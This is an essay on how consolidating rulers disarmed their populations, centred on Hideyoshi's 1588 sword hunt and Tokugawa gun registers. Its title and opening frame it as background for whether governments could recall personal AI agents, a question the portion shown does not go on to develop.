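# How consolidating rulers disarmed their populations, and whether personal AI agents could be recalled

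## What disarming a population involves

A disarmament campaign is a ruler's organised effort to take away subjects' weapons or stop their use. Such campaigns tend to come early in a new regime, or soon after a conquest or revolt, when the ruler is consolidating power by bringing rival holders of force, such as lords, clans and armed villages, under one central authority. Toyotomi Hideyoshi attempted disarmament in Japan in 1588, as did the British Parliament in the Scottish Highlands from 1716 and the Allied occupiers in Japan in 1945.

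None of these authorities could send an official to collect every sword and gun, so they depended on people to bring weapons in, often people who had good reason to keep them. Why do subjects give up their means of force when a new authority orders them to?

A personal AI agent is AI software that acts for one person over time, using that person's accounts, files and tools. Someone might compare it to a privately owned weapon because it adds to what one person can do to others and its owner may come to rely on it against other people's agents. A government might then want a recall, which is an order or decision that takes an AI model away from its users. Some agents depend on hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, and others on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and copy.

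### Possession, carriage and use

Rulers have issued quite different orders under the name of disarmament. A possession ban forbids owning a weapon, a carriage ban forbids wearing it in public, and a use ban forbids using it on people. These bans differ most in what it takes to enforce them. Any passer-by can see a man breaking a carriage ban, and someone who breaks a use ban usually leaves a victim or a witness. But a gun hidden under the floorboards can't be seen from the street, so officials who mean to enforce a possession ban eventually have to go into houses.

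*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), which draws on the work of Japanese historians, shows that Japan tried all of these. In 1610 the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from Edo (now Tokyo), forbade villagers to fight over land or water with bows, spears or guns, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. The villagers kept the weapons. In 1683 the townspeople of Edo lost the right to carry swords in the street but could still own them. In 1876 the Meiji government, which had replaced the shogunate, restricted the wearing of swords to soldiers, police and other authorised people on duty. The edict covered only open display, so a man could still lawfully take his sword across town in a bag. A general ban on civilians possessing guns and swords came only in 1946, under the Allied Occupation, and officials could still license hunting guns and valuable artistic swords.

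Accounts in English have often confused these orders with one another. Japanese historians disagree about details, but they agree that villagers owned guns throughout the more than two centuries after 1637, in some domains more of them than the warriors did. The central government mostly restricted who could wear a sword, and even Hideyoshi's edict of 1588, which on its face banned possession, worked largely as a ban on carrying weapons. These historians reject the account of Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, who argued in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free for more than two centuries. Researchers on small arms repeated Perrin's account, as did David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, who concluded that only a dictatorship could have achieved this.

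The mistake matters to anyone looking for precedents. Perrin describes a government that removed the weapons from homes across a whole country without a modern police force. According to the historians, the government did something much easier by leaving the weapons where they were and making people afraid to use them on each other.

### Five tasks

A ruler who wants the weapons themselves must find them, collect them, check that people have not hidden any, stop people from replacing them, and reduce people's need for weapons.

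Weapons are easy to find if somebody has already made a list of them. When the occupiers told the Japanese government in 1945 to collect civilian arms, Japanese officials objected that the police already had civilian guns registered and under control. They meant this as a reason to leave the guns alone, but such a register can also be used to find and collect them. Without one, officials have to rely on searches, informers and the owners' honesty.

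Collecting weapons requires a place, a date, somebody to receive them and a decision about what to do with them afterwards. That decision matters because weapons that are stored rather than melted down can be returned. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, a rare case of villagers and lords shooting at each other in earnest, the lord of the Karatsu domain confiscated the surviving rebels' guns, swords, bows and spears. He then lost his post for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the weapons back.

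Checking is probably the hardest of the five, because a household that hands in one gun, perhaps an old or broken one, may still have another. Enomoto reports that during the Occupation each Japanese prefecture seems to have gone through five or six rounds of collection, and that police also inspected homes. Officials presumably repeated the collections because they believed that earlier rounds had missed some weapons.

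The remaining stock is what people still hold after a campaign. It can grow again through replacement, which means making, importing or copying new items after the old ones are surrendered. Guns spread into Japan by copying. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the country's land and transport ministry, the lord of the island of Tanegashima bought two matchlock muskets from Portuguese traders in 1543 and ordered a local sword maker, Yaita Kinbei, to replicate them. Yaita became the country's first gunsmith. The shogunate later tightly restricted manufacture as well as possession. A government can hope to do this while a weapon needs a specialist's workshop, but has much less hope if a farmer can make the weapon at home.

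Reducing people's need for weapons is slower and looks less like disarmament. Before Hideyoshi unified Japan, villagers had to defend themselves against outlaws, plunderers and aggressive neighbours. Afterwards the domain lords took over their defence, and the central government began to settle disputes between villages through hearings and judgments. Enomoto argues that villagers then had less reason to carry weapons. They still needed guns to protect their fields from animals such as wild boar, because the authorities did not do this for them.

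### The owner's choice

The position of a single owner can be put as an inequality. Write *p* for the chance that the authorities catch someone who keeps a weapon, *F* for the penalty, and *V* for the value of keeping it, with *F* and *V* in the same units. The owner surrenders the weapon if

*p* × *F* > *V*

Suppose, for illustration, that a gun is worth 10 to a farmer, the penalty for keeping it is 60, and the authorities discover one hidden gun in ten. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 60 = 6, which is less than 10, so the farmer keeps the gun. If the ruler doubles the rate of discovery to one in five, the expected penalty rises to 12 and the farmer gives the gun up. Doubling the penalty to 120 has the same effect in this calculation and costs the ruler far less than doubling the searches. But neighbours and village headmen may be slower to inform on a man who will hang than on a man who will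 pay a fine, in which case the probability of discovery, *p*, falls as the penalty, *F*, rises.

Owners act on their own estimate of *p*. In occupied Japan people heard, sometimes from the police, that the foreign troops had special detectors and would court-martial anyone they found with arms. Many believed it. Some gave up their weapons, and others buried them deep underground. The simple inequality leaves out burial, which lowers *p* but also lowers *V*, because a buried gun is not much help when somebody is breaking down the door. A campaign that leads owners to bury their guns has failed as a possession ban, but it may have achieved most of what a use ban is for.

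A worse complication is that *V* depends on whether the neighbours keep their guns. A gun used mainly to scare crows is worth about the same whoever else has one, but a gun kept for protection is worth more when the people next door have kept theirs.

Suppose that in a hamlet of ten households, a gun is worth 2 to each household for hunting, plus 1 for every neighbour who is still armed, and the expected penalty for keeping one remains 6. If all nine neighbours keep their guns, keeping one is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so the tenth household keeps its gun too. If all nine surrender theirs, keeping one is worth only 2, so the tenth household surrenders its gun. Both outcomes are stable under the same law, penalty and searches, and which one occurs depends entirely on what the households expect of one another. The tipping point is four armed neighbours, where keeping a gun is worth exactly 6.

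Suppose that three of the ten will keep their guns whatever the penalty, perhaps because they are robbers or are good at hiding things. If the other seven trust each other to obey, a gun is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to each of them, which is less than 6, so they surrender. Each has then given up something worth 5 to it, whereas in a fully disarmed hamlet it would have given up something worth 2. The order has left the obedient households at the mercy of the three that are still armed. The clans that stayed loyal to the government in the Scottish Highlands made this complaint after they had handed in their arms. If five households are defiant instead of three, keeping a gun is worth at least 7 to each of the others, so nobody surrenders and the campaign collapses.

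A ruler can get around this by disarming everybody on the same day, so that nobody has to go first, by starting with the dangerous households, or by making armed neighbours less frightening. Suppose that patrols and courts cut the value that each armed neighbour adds to a gun from 1 to 0.4. Keeping a gun is then worth 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 even if all nine neighbours keep theirs. That is below 6, so a household will surrender its gun without having to trust anybody except the ruler. Reducing the need for guns may therefore contribute the most to disarmament, even though it seems the least like disarmament.

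Owners were only partly the calculating individuals described so far. They also kept weapons out of pride or loyalty to a chief. Rulers, too, sometimes threatened groups rather than individuals. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to destroy whole villages, which gave every villager a reason to restrain the others.

### Athens, Qin and *The Prince*

Peisistratus disarmed the citizens of Athens by a trick, according to Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*. He had twice ruled the city as tyrant and twice lost power when, in the middle of the sixth century BC, he returned with mercenaries and foreign allies and captured it. He then ordered the citizens to parade in full armour at the Theseum, a temple precinct, and began a speech. When they called out that they could not hear him, he told them to come up to the entrance of the Acropolis. While he spoke at length, his men gathered up the arms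 and locked them in nearby chambers. Once they signalled that they had finished, he told the crowd what had happened to their weapons and advised them to go home and look after their private affairs, while he managed the affairs of the state.

If the story is true, Peisistratus gave owners no choice about giving up their weapons. The citizens themselves carried the weapons to one place at one hour, so he needed no search, and they all lost them at the same moment, so nobody was left exposed for having obeyed. He also met people's needs by lending money to poor farmers and touring the villages to settle disputes in person. Aristotle says the loans were partly meant to keep the farmers scattered over the countryside, with neither the wish nor the time for politics. The parade story should be treated with some caution, because Aristotle was writing some two centuries later and stories of clever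 tyrants evidently circulated in more than one version. He rejects a similar one about Peisistratus's son Hippias, who supposedly made the marchers in a procession put down their arms and then caught those with hidden daggers. Aristotle points out that Athenians of that time did not carry arms in processions.

The First Emperor of Qin, who finished conquering the rival Chinese states in 221 BC, worked on a much larger scale and in the open. He collected the empire's arms at his capital, Xianyang, and had them melted down and cast into twelve human statues, "in order to weaken the people of the empire". The quotation comes from an essay by Jia Yi, a critic of Qin under the dynasty that replaced it, so the motive is an opponent's interpretation. Pagan Image Vault's *Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China (259-210 BCE)* (2023) reproduces the passage from Burton Watson's translation of the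 historian Sima Qian. The evidence for the statues themselves is stronger. *The First Emperor and sculpture in China* (Nickel, 2013) dates the giant bronze figures outside the palace to 221 BC, and Chinese accounts put the weight of each at 30 tons or more.

The emperor claimed complete success, declaring in an inscription on Mount Langya that the common people "have laid aside weapons and armor". Sima quotes the inscription in *The Legalist Polices of the Qin*. No count of the weapons survives to check the claim, nor does any description of how officials collected them. The order of 213 BC against forbidden books gives a better idea of Qin methods. Owners who did not destroy the books within thirty days faced a tattooed face and hard labour at the Great Wall. Officers who knew of certain related offences and failed to report them faced the same punishment as the offenders. Books on medicine,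 divination and agriculture were exempt.

The peace lasted twelve years, until revolt broke out in 209 BC. *The Grand Scribe's Records* (Ssu-ma, 1994, an older spelling of the same historian's name) describes how it reached the south-east. Xiang Liang, from a family of generals whose kingdom Qin had destroyed, used to take charge of labour levies and funerals in the district. He secretly trained his retainers and the local young men in the arts of war, and so learned what each of them could do. When the revolt came, his nephew Xiang Yu beheaded the governor with a sword and cut down almost a hundred of the staff, and the two of them raised an army. Swords had plainly survived the melting, or people had made new ones. But the Xiangs' main asset was a body of men who knew and trusted each other, which the emperor could not confiscate as he had the weapons.

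Machiavelli thought that a ruler should not disarm the people of his own state. In chapter 20 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he lists disarmament among the methods princes use to hold a state, along with building fortresses and keeping towns divided by faction. He warns that no final judgement is possible without the particulars of each case, but he still asserts that no new prince has ever disarmed his subjects. New princes have armed them instead, he says, and "these arms become your own", because the men the prince suspected become faithful and those who were already faithful stay so. This advice rests on the idea that people fight for whoever trusts them with weapons. His historical claim is wrong, as Athens and Qin both show.

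Machiavelli reverses the advice for a state that a prince annexes to one he already holds. LitCharts' *The Prince*, a study guide, quotes a version in which the prince "must disarm his new subjects, except for those who were his partisans". In time he must weaken the partisans too, until only his own soldiers bear arms. Peisistratus, who took Athens with hired troops, fits this half of the chapter better than the other, and so does the First Emperor in the six states he conquered. The exception for partisans deliberately creates the situation that the seven obedient households fell into by accident. It gives the prince armed friends among unarmed neighbours, at least until he disarms the friends too.

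## Hideyoshi's sword hunt of 1588

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi was roughly in the position of Machiavelli's prince who has annexed new territory. He governed Japan as regent to the emperor, had conquered the southern island of Kyushu only the year before, and did not yet control the east or the north. Many people in his new provinces had weapons and knew how to use them.

### Armed villages and temples

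Japan had been in civil war for more than a century, and according to *Exploring Japanese History*, farmers commonly owned swords, bows, spears and simple firearms. Many were part-time soldiers. Farmers also joined *ikki*, sworn leagues of villagers, local warriors or Buddhist believers that resisted taxes and sometimes drove out the lord who imposed them. Some great temples also had armed followers.

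Earlier rulers had targeted these weapons on a smaller scale. SamuraiWiki's *Sword Hunt* names Hojo Yasutoki, who governed for the Kamakura shogunate in the thirteenth century, and Shibata Katsuie, a general who served Hideyoshi's former master, Oda Nobunaga.

Hideyoshi had already disarmed a monastery. In 1585 he marched into Kii province against the Negoro temple and the Saika league, and came to terms with the monks of Mount Koya. Yabe's *The Purpose and Process of Creating the Sword Hunting Order* (2021) quotes a letter in which Hideyoshi described the bargain. The whole monastery had sealed an oath in blood to give up all weapons and devote itself to worship. Hideyoshi confirmed its lands, gave it ten thousand koku of rice to rebuild its main hall (one koku would feed a person for about a year), and put a monk he trusted, Mokujiki Ogo, in charge. The monks were compensated for their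 weapons, but they were bargaining with a man whose army had just overrun their neighbours.

### The rising in Higo

After conquering Kyushu in 1587, Hideyoshi gave the province of Higo to a general named Sassa Narimasa, who began surveying the land for tax almost at once. Within months the local warriors rebelled, with villagers among their followers, and Hideyoshi had to send neighbouring lords to stop them. In 1588 he made Narimasa kill himself and divided most of Higo between two other men.

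Hideyoshi issued the sword hunt edict that same summer. The historian Yamamoto Hirofumi argues that its main purpose was to disarm Kyushu after the rising. The surviving copies support this. Yabe lists seven recipients as nearly certain, and five of them were lords with land in Kyushu, including Kato Kiyomasa, one of the new lords of Higo. The other two were the lord of Awaji, an island in the Inland Sea, and a temple called Kozanji.

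The rising had also shown Hideyoshi a danger in his plan to survey and tax the whole country. A survey in Higo had set off the revolt because the people being surveyed could fight.

### The three articles

The edict is dated the eighth day of the seventh month, late August in the Western calendar. In its first article Hideyoshi strictly forbade the farmers of all provinces to possess swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns or any other kind of weapon. The Japanese text that Yabe prints gives his reasoning a little more fully than the usual English translation does. Farmers who store up tools they don't need, he wrote, will hold back their taxes, plot risings and wrong the warriors who hold the land. They must of course be punished, but then their fields go untilled and yield nothing. He therefore ordered the lord of each province, the warriors holding fiefs there and the local deputies to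 collect all the weapons and send them in.

Hideyoshi's argument for the sword hunt was about tax revenue. He had no doubt that he could kill rebellious farmers, but that would leave fewer people to plant rice, so he preferred to take their weapons before they rebelled.

In the second article, Hideyoshi presented the confiscation as a religious gift. He promised not to waste the swords and short swords, which builders would use as nails and clamps for a Great Buddha then under construction at Hokoji, a temple in Kyoto. He said this would benefit the farmers in this life and also "in the lives to come" (translation from Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*).

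The third article promises worldly prosperity to farmers who own only farm tools and devote themselves to their fields, and to their children and grandchildren. Hideyoshi attributed the edict to his compassion for farmers and cited Yao, a legendary Chinese sage-king who pacified his realm and turned precious swords into farm implements. The Kobayakawa family's copy adds that this had no precedent in Japan, but the copy sent to Awaji does not. Japanese rulers had confiscated swords before, so the claim was true only in the narrow sense that none had made them into ploughs, which Hideyoshi was not proposing to do either.

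The religious promise did not convince everyone. Nine days after the date of the order, a monk at the Tamon'in, part of the Kofukuji temple in Nara, recorded in a diary the official explanation that farmers would stop dying in sword fights and would benefit in the next life because their swords had become nails. He added that people said the real purpose was to prevent risings, and he called the order a stratagem. Hideyoshi had stated that purpose openly in the edict's first article, but the monk wrote as if it were a secret. Perhaps officials told the public only the pious part of the edict and kept the part about taxes and risings for the lords.

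### From the regent's seal to the village

Hideyoshi's secretaries wrote out the edict many times and stamped the copies with his red seal. Nineteen originals and later copies survive, and Yamamoto points out that no two have exactly the same wording. He suggests that one secretary read the text aloud while others took it down.

Messengers then took the copies to individual daimyo, the lords who governed Japan's domains and carried out central orders there. Yabe found one delivery described in an account of a journey to Kyoto by Mori Terumoto, the most powerful lord in western Honshu. Mori left his castle on the seventh day of the month. On the eleventh, a letter under the regent's seal about timber for the Great Buddha and "the sword hunt in his provinces" reached him at an inn.

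The lord then had to pass the order to his fief-holders and deputies, who collected the weapons. These men already took taxes from the villages and presumably dealt with the headmen every year, so Hideyoshi needed no new officials. But he also had no way of his own to see what happened in a village.

Finally, the lord sent in the weapons. Within about ten weeks, Hideyoshi had written to Ryuzoji Masaie, whose lands were in the Kyushu province of Hizen, to acknowledge that Masaie had promptly collected and delivered the farmers' swords and short swords. Some of the metal was probably meant for Mokujiki Ogo, the monk who ran Mount Koya and was in charge of building the Great Buddha. Ogo also founded Kozanji, the temple that kept a copy of the edict.

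The edict sets no deadline and no number of weapons to collect. It states no penalty for a farmer who merely keeps a sword, or for a lord who collects too few. It doesn't provide for house searches or stop smiths from making replacements. An owner deciding whether to surrender a weapon therefore faced an unstated penalty, *F*, and a chance of discovery, *p*, that depended on how much effort each lord made.

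Hideyoshi's edict against piracy was stricter than the sword hunt edict. It carries the same date, although Yabe argues that secretaries drew it up at least twenty days later and backdated it. Local officials had to question every boatman and fisherman and make them sign oaths against piracy, and the lord of the province then forwarded the oaths to Hideyoshi. A fief-holder whose negligence let pirates operate would lose the land forever.

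The hunt seems to have been patchy. A standard Japanese historical dictionary lists sword hunts in eleven provinces, one of them in the far north, which Hideyoshi did not yet rule in 1588. Yabe counts more than forty provinces under his control for which the dictionary lists no hunts. These include Higo, even though its new lord had a copy of the edict.

Yabe concludes that Hideyoshi never meant the edict for the whole country. The list doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody collected swords. Maeda Toshiie, whose lands were in Noto and Kaga on the northern coast, is not known to have received the edict, yet he carried out a hunt in the eleventh month of 1588. Yabe suggests that he had seen or heard what others were doing.

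In 1590, when Hideyoshi extended his rule to the far north, he announced that farmers in all of Japan's sixty-odd provinces had already given up every kind of weapon, and that the two northern provinces must now do the same. Like the First Emperor of Qin, who had made a similar boast, Hideyoshi had a reason to claim complete success, since people obey an order more readily if they believe everyone else already has.

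### What one county handed over

One set of figures survives for a single county in Kaga province with about 3,400 households. The rates below are calculated from the totals on SamuraiWiki.

| Item | Number | Per 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| Swords | 1,073 | 32 |
| Short swords | 1,540 | 45 |
| Daggers | 700 | 21 |
| All blades | 3,313 | 97 |
| Spears | 160 | 5 |

The blades come to roughly one per household, which is a lot for a district of farmers and confirms that villagers were armed. Officials must have actively enforced the order, since a proclamation alone would not have brought in more than 3,000 blades from a single county.

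An average of about one blade per household could mean that every house brought one, or that a few hundred families of part-time soldiers brought several each while their neighbours brought nothing. The daggers may not have been weapons either. Nakasendo Way's *Sword Hunt* calls them knives, and if they were small everyday knives, the officials collected only about three swords for every four households. Nobody counted what people owned beforehand, so the number of blades left is unknown. The officials took about half if households had owned two each on average, and nearly all if they had owned one.

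Sources also disagree about another item, of which the county handed over 500. Nakasendo Way and other popular accounts list 500 guns, but SamuraiWiki, which cites a Japanese collection of documents, lists 500 suits of armour. Guns and armour are hard to confuse in any language, so at least one translator must have guessed at an unfamiliar word. It may have been *kogai*, a skewer-like implement that fits into a sword's scabbard and was used for arranging the hair, among other things. That would fit a list of swords, short swords and small knives, but the identification is unconfirmed.

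The 500 guns should therefore not count as evidence that Hideyoshi took firearms from farmers, because the entry may refer to scabbard fittings, in which case the itemised return contains no guns. If the entry does refer to guns, the county gave up about one for every seven households, which would suggest a determined effort to collect firearms.

The spear count is more reliable. Spears were a standard weapon of foot soldiers in these wars, but the county handed over only one for every twenty-one households. Either the farmers had few spears, or they kept them and the collectors did not press very hard.

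### General disarmament or a mark of rank

Japanese schoolbooks still give the older explanation of the edict, that Hideyoshi took weapons from farmers to prevent risings and keep them farming. Yabe traces this explanation to a 1943 essay by the historian Kuwata Tadachika. Kuwata thought the policy began with the leagues in Kii in 1585, moved on to the armed temples and then spread to the domains of the daimyo. He believed that officials had carried it out thoroughly, separated soldiers, monks and farmers, and so helped bring about the long peace under the Tokugawa shoguns.

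Fujiki Hisashi, the historian whose research underlies much of Enomoto's account, denied that anyone enforced the first article as written. In his reading, Hideyoshi mainly wanted to distinguish warriors from farmers by controlling who could wear a sword and a short sword, and the villages kept most of their other weapons.

Fujiki bases part of his case on the edict itself. The first article lists every kind of weapon, but the second, on what will happen to the confiscated weapons, mentions only swords and short swords. Hideyoshi's letter to Ryuzoji names the same two. Officials who understood the order as a hunt for swords would have interpreted it according to the second article.

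Enomoto cites orders allowing farmers to keep guns for use against boar, deer, bears, monkeys and birds. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, the authorities seem to have banned people from firing guns, but they did not ban owning them. Some townspeople who did not farm could wear swords under licence. Enforcement was also uneven, and there are records of farmers who continued to own bows, spears, guns and even swords, and to wear short swords.

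The uneven execution is weak evidence of what Hideyoshi wanted, because a failed attempt at general disarmament would look the same. The hunting permits are better evidence, because officials who try and fail to seize guns don't usually issue permits to keep them. Even so, a ruler can ban a weapon and make exceptions, as the Allied occupiers later did. The ban on firing near the castle is harder to reconcile with the older view, because if Hideyoshi had been determined to remove farmers' guns anywhere, he would surely have started near his own castle.

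The Kaga return partly fits Fujiki's reading. Most of what the county gave up was swords, as he would expect, but it also gave up 160 spears, which nobody wore to show rank. The confiscation also fits his reading poorly, because a ruler who cares only about who wears swords can ban wearing them and let people keep them at home, as the shogunate did with Edo's townspeople in 1683. Hideyoshi's officials took thousands of swords away, so in that county, at least, they enforced a ban on possessing swords, whatever they did about guns.

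Fujiki's reading still explains more than Kuwata's. Villages still had guns after 1603, which is very hard to explain if Hideyoshi had already taken them. But Fujiki's reading is compatible with Hideyoshi worrying about risings. He gave preventing them as his reason for the hunt, a year after the rising in Higo, and a contemporary in Nara believed this was his real motive. He may have thought that men who no longer wore swords would be less inclined to see themselves as fighters.

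Fujita Tatsuo offers one of two other explanations that don't centre on the farmers. He connects the edict with the Great Buddha and argues that Hideyoshi wanted to set up a system for transporting nails and clamps to Kyoto. The letter that reached Mori at the inn does mention timber and swords together. The Kaga blades, at well under a kilogram each, would have yielded perhaps one or two tonnes of steel, enough for a useful quantity of nails. But if Hideyoshi needed iron, he could have ordered it without telling his lords about rents and revolts.

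Yabe believes that Hideyoshi aimed the edict at the daimyo. A few months earlier, during the emperor's visit to Hideyoshi's palace in Kyoto, nearly thirty lords had sworn in writing to obey Hideyoshi in everything. Only one of them, Otomo Yoshimune, is known to have received the sword hunt edict. Most of the other known recipients had missed the ceremony. Yabe infers that Hideyoshi used the edict to show these absent lords that they now had to obey him, and that fear of farmers had little to do with it.

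Two lords do not easily fit this argument. Otomo had sworn the oath but still received the edict. Uesugi Kagekatsu had missed the ceremony, but no copy survives among his family's papers. Yabe's explanation is that Otomo completed the set of Kyushu lords, and that Uesugi had since risen to a court rank whose holders stood above such orders. Yamamoto's idea that Hideyoshi was disarming Kyushu after the Higo rising covers both men without a separate explanation for each, because Otomo's lands were in Kyushu and Uesugi's were far away on the northern coast of Honshu. The copy sent to the lord of Awaji does not easily fit Yamamoto's idea, since Awaji is far from Kyushu. Yabe plausibly explains that copy as a companion to the piracy edict.

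Yabe is nevertheless right about how the edict worked. Hideyoshi addressed it to lords, and a lord who sent him a cartload of farmers' swords showed obedience even if the farmers had more at home. This may be why he set no targets and arranged no inspections. In Kyushu, which he had just conquered, he had reason to worry about both the villagers and their lords.

### Surveys, status edicts and courts

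The hunt was one of several measures through which Hideyoshi tried to settle who farmed, who fought and who judged disputes. The land surveys mattered most to ordinary villagers. Officials drew up a land register for each village and taxed the village as a unit. *Exploring Japanese History* puts the authorities' share at two-thirds of the harvest, which helps explain why they preferred farmers without weapons. In 1591 Hideyoshi had the daimyo submit registers and maps of their domains, which he also used to set the military service each lord owed.

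Land surveys did not always precede the confiscation of swords. The Shimazu, who ruled the far south of Kyushu, received the edict in 1588, but the survey papers in the University of Tokyo's *Documents Concerning the Survey and the Grant of the Shimadzu Fiefs, 1594-1595* date from six or seven years later. Officials in such places collected weapons without even an up-to-date list of fields.

An edict of 1591 forbade warriors and their attendants to become farmers or merchants, and forbade farmers to leave their fields for trade or paid labour. Warriors could not take on attendants who had run away from another master. Villagers had to look for warriors who had settled among them, and if they hid one, the authorities would punish the whole village. A census in 1592 recorded the number of households in each village and the sex, approximate age and occupation of their members. Hideyoshi was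 about to invade Korea and wanted to know how many soldiers and labourers he could raise.

Historians have usually called these measures together *heino bunri*, the separation of warriors and farmers. Hirai Kazusa, whose work Yabe summarises, divides this separation into five changes that need not have happened together: soldiering became a specialist's job, warriors and farmers came to hold land in different ways, warriors moved to new places, farmers lost the right to weapons, and the two groups became separate legal classes. Hirai asks whether Hideyoshi ever intended to make the daimyo carry out all five.

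Popular accounts tend to read Hideyoshi's whole programme into the sword hunt. Nakasendo Way, for example, credits the edict with forcing all samurai to live in their lord's castle, but none of the edict's three articles says this. The order of 1591 looks at least as much like preparation for a war as a plan for society, since a ruler raising an army needs his soldiers to stay in service and his farmers to keep growing rice.

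Hideyoshi also tried to stop the fighting that made weapons worth having. In what historians call the *sobujirei*, or order for a general peace, he is supposed to have forbidden daimyo to fight each other and required them to bring territorial disputes to him. According to Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Sobuji-rei (惣無事令)*, he issued it in Kyushu in late 1585 and threatened severe punishment for any lord who disobeyed. Fujiki, who first proposed in 1978 that this order existed, saw it as the centre of a "Toyotomi peace" that also included the sword hunt and bans on piracy and armed brawls.

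Other historians doubt that there was such a law. In *A General Peace Prevailed, but No Order for a General Peace*, Fujii re-examines the letter from Hideyoshi in which Fujiki first found the term, and argues that Hideyoshi never issued a general order. Yabe notes that recent research has tended to agree, and adds that Hideyoshi demanded ceasefires from lords outside his control, often as a step towards conquering them, but sent the sword hunt edict to lords who had already submitted.

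The dispute affects how much Hideyoshi is thought to have planned, but it changes little about what he did. He judged boundary disputes between domains and ordered the lords to make peace, as Enomoto reports. Tani Tetsuya, a historian who has studied lawsuits brought by villages in and around the capital region, says the regime began handling these suits in an organised way in about 1588, the year of the sword hunt.

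A court that enforced its judgments lowered *V*, which gave farmers a better reason to leave their swords at home than the promise of a Great Buddha did. But villagers still wanted guns to use against wild boar, and Hideyoshi's survey and census had given officials lists of fields and people but not firearms.

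## Registered guns in Tokugawa villages, 1603 to 1867

Tokugawa Ieyasu, formerly Hideyoshi's most powerful vassal, became shogun in 1603, and his family governed Japan until 1867. Noel Perrin wrote in a 1979 book that the Japanese gave up guns under the Tokugawa and went back to the sword. Enomoto suggests that the story may have attracted readers who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons, because it described a country that had chosen to give up a military technology. Michael Ashkenazi, one of the small-arms researchers who repeated the story, introduced the Japanese case in 2012 with a mock prize for the most successful gun-control programme.

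Perrin's claim is easy to test, because Tokugawa officials eventually did what Hideyoshi's had not done and wrote down who had guns.

### What officials counted

The domain of Kumamoto lay in Higo, the province where the rising of 1587 had helped prompt the sword hunt. Its lord, Hosokawa Tadatoshi, surveyed villagers' guns in the major parts of the domain and found 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Some of that increase may reflect better counting, but Tadatoshi clearly wasn't trying to disarm anyone. In 1633, forty-five years after Hideyoshi forbade farmers to own blades, Tadatoshi had ordered ordinary villagers to wear a short sword and headmen to wear both a sword and a short sword, and he fined those who did not.

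Other domains also had hundreds or thousands of village guns. The Sendai figures come from Murakami (村上), in *猟師鉄砲の地域格差*, a study of hunters' guns in northern Japan. The rest come from Enomoto.

| Place | Year | Guns in villages | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, major parts | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Kumamoto, major parts | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | over 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
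| Sendai | 1689 | 3,813 | spread over 435 villages |
| Shiiba | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba | 1836 | 586 | |

Shiiba, a group of mountain villages in Kyushu where people hunted, had nearly one gun for every two households. In Matsumoto, in the mountains of central Japan, villagers had at least five times as many guns as the warriors responsible for keeping them in order. Murakami could not trace the Sendai figure for 1689 to an original document, but a 1756 record lists 3,802 hunters' guns there, so the earlier figure is probably about right.

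The number of guns varied greatly between domains. In Hirosaki, at the northern tip of Honshu, Murakami found only five hunters with guns in records covering almost half a century, so Perrin's account is nearly right for that domain.

SamuraiWiki (2012), summarising the work of the historian David Howell, gives an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan at any given time. Howell warns in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that this estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be much higher. The village registers are firmer evidence, but they probably undercount too, because hidden guns went unregistered.

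### Shimabara and Amakusa

Perrin writes that the Japanese gave up guns after 1637, the year villagers used them against a government army. An estimated 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in Shimabara, in western Kyushu, and in the nearby Amakusa islands. The government sent about 120,000 men with cannon and still had trouble defeating them. Enomoto thinks one reason may be that the villagers were good shots from constantly shooting at boar and deer.

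The army killed most of the rebels and their families, about 37,000 people. The lord of Karatsu, Terazawa Katataka, then disarmed the rebels who were left in his territory. There can't have been many of them, but he took 324 guns, 1,450 swords and short swords, and some bows and spears. His territory was in Kyushu, where Hideyoshi had sent most of the known copies of his edict only fifty years earlier. Either the collectors of 1588 had missed many blades or the villagers had since replaced them.

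Yamazaki Ieharu, whom the shogunate appointed in Terazawa's place, returned the villagers' weapons immediately after he took office in 1639, even though the revolt had given Japan's rulers a strong reason to disarm the villages for good. Enomoto gives no motive. The territory had just lost a large part of its farming population, and Yamazaki needed the survivors to grow food on land where boar would eat it. He may also have wanted to show them that he was a different kind of lord. The shogunate had dismissed Terazawa for letting the revolt happen, but it evidently let Yamazaki return the rebels' guns.

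### From local orders to a national survey

The shogunate governed its own lands directly, many of them in the Kanto, the region around Edo, and left the daimyo to run the rest of the country. Its gun rules began near Edo. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) lists confiscations in a few provinces in the 1630s and 1640s. In 1657 the shogunate issued rules for the Kanto under which hunters, and farmers who needed guns against animals, could keep them, while officials could confiscate the others. Peace had left many samurai without masters, and the shogunate mainly worried that they would turn to banditry and get hold of guns.

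In 1662 the shogunate tightened its rules so that only hunters could have guns in the mountain districts of the Kanto. This left some villages with many boar and no one allowed to shoot them, and in 1676 the shogunate allowed guns in mountain villages that could not manage without a hunter.

Tsunayoshi, the fifth shogun, who is best known for his laws protecting dogs and other animals, extended the system to the whole country in 1687. He ordered every domain to inspect its villages and report their guns in three classes. The first was scaring guns, which farmers loaded with powder but no ball to frighten animals off their crops. The second was hunting guns, which people who lived by hunting could load with ball. The third was guns for self-defence, which a few households in dangerous places could keep. Scaring guns and hunting guns were physically the same, so a farmer could turn one into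 the other by adding a ball.

The daimyo carried out this order in very different ways. Sendai confiscated fewer than 200 of its 3,813 village guns and licensed the rest as hunters' guns. In Matsumoto, according to Galindo García's figures, inspectors confiscated 500 guns and licensed 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. Villagers there lost almost half their guns but still had more than twice as many as the warriors.

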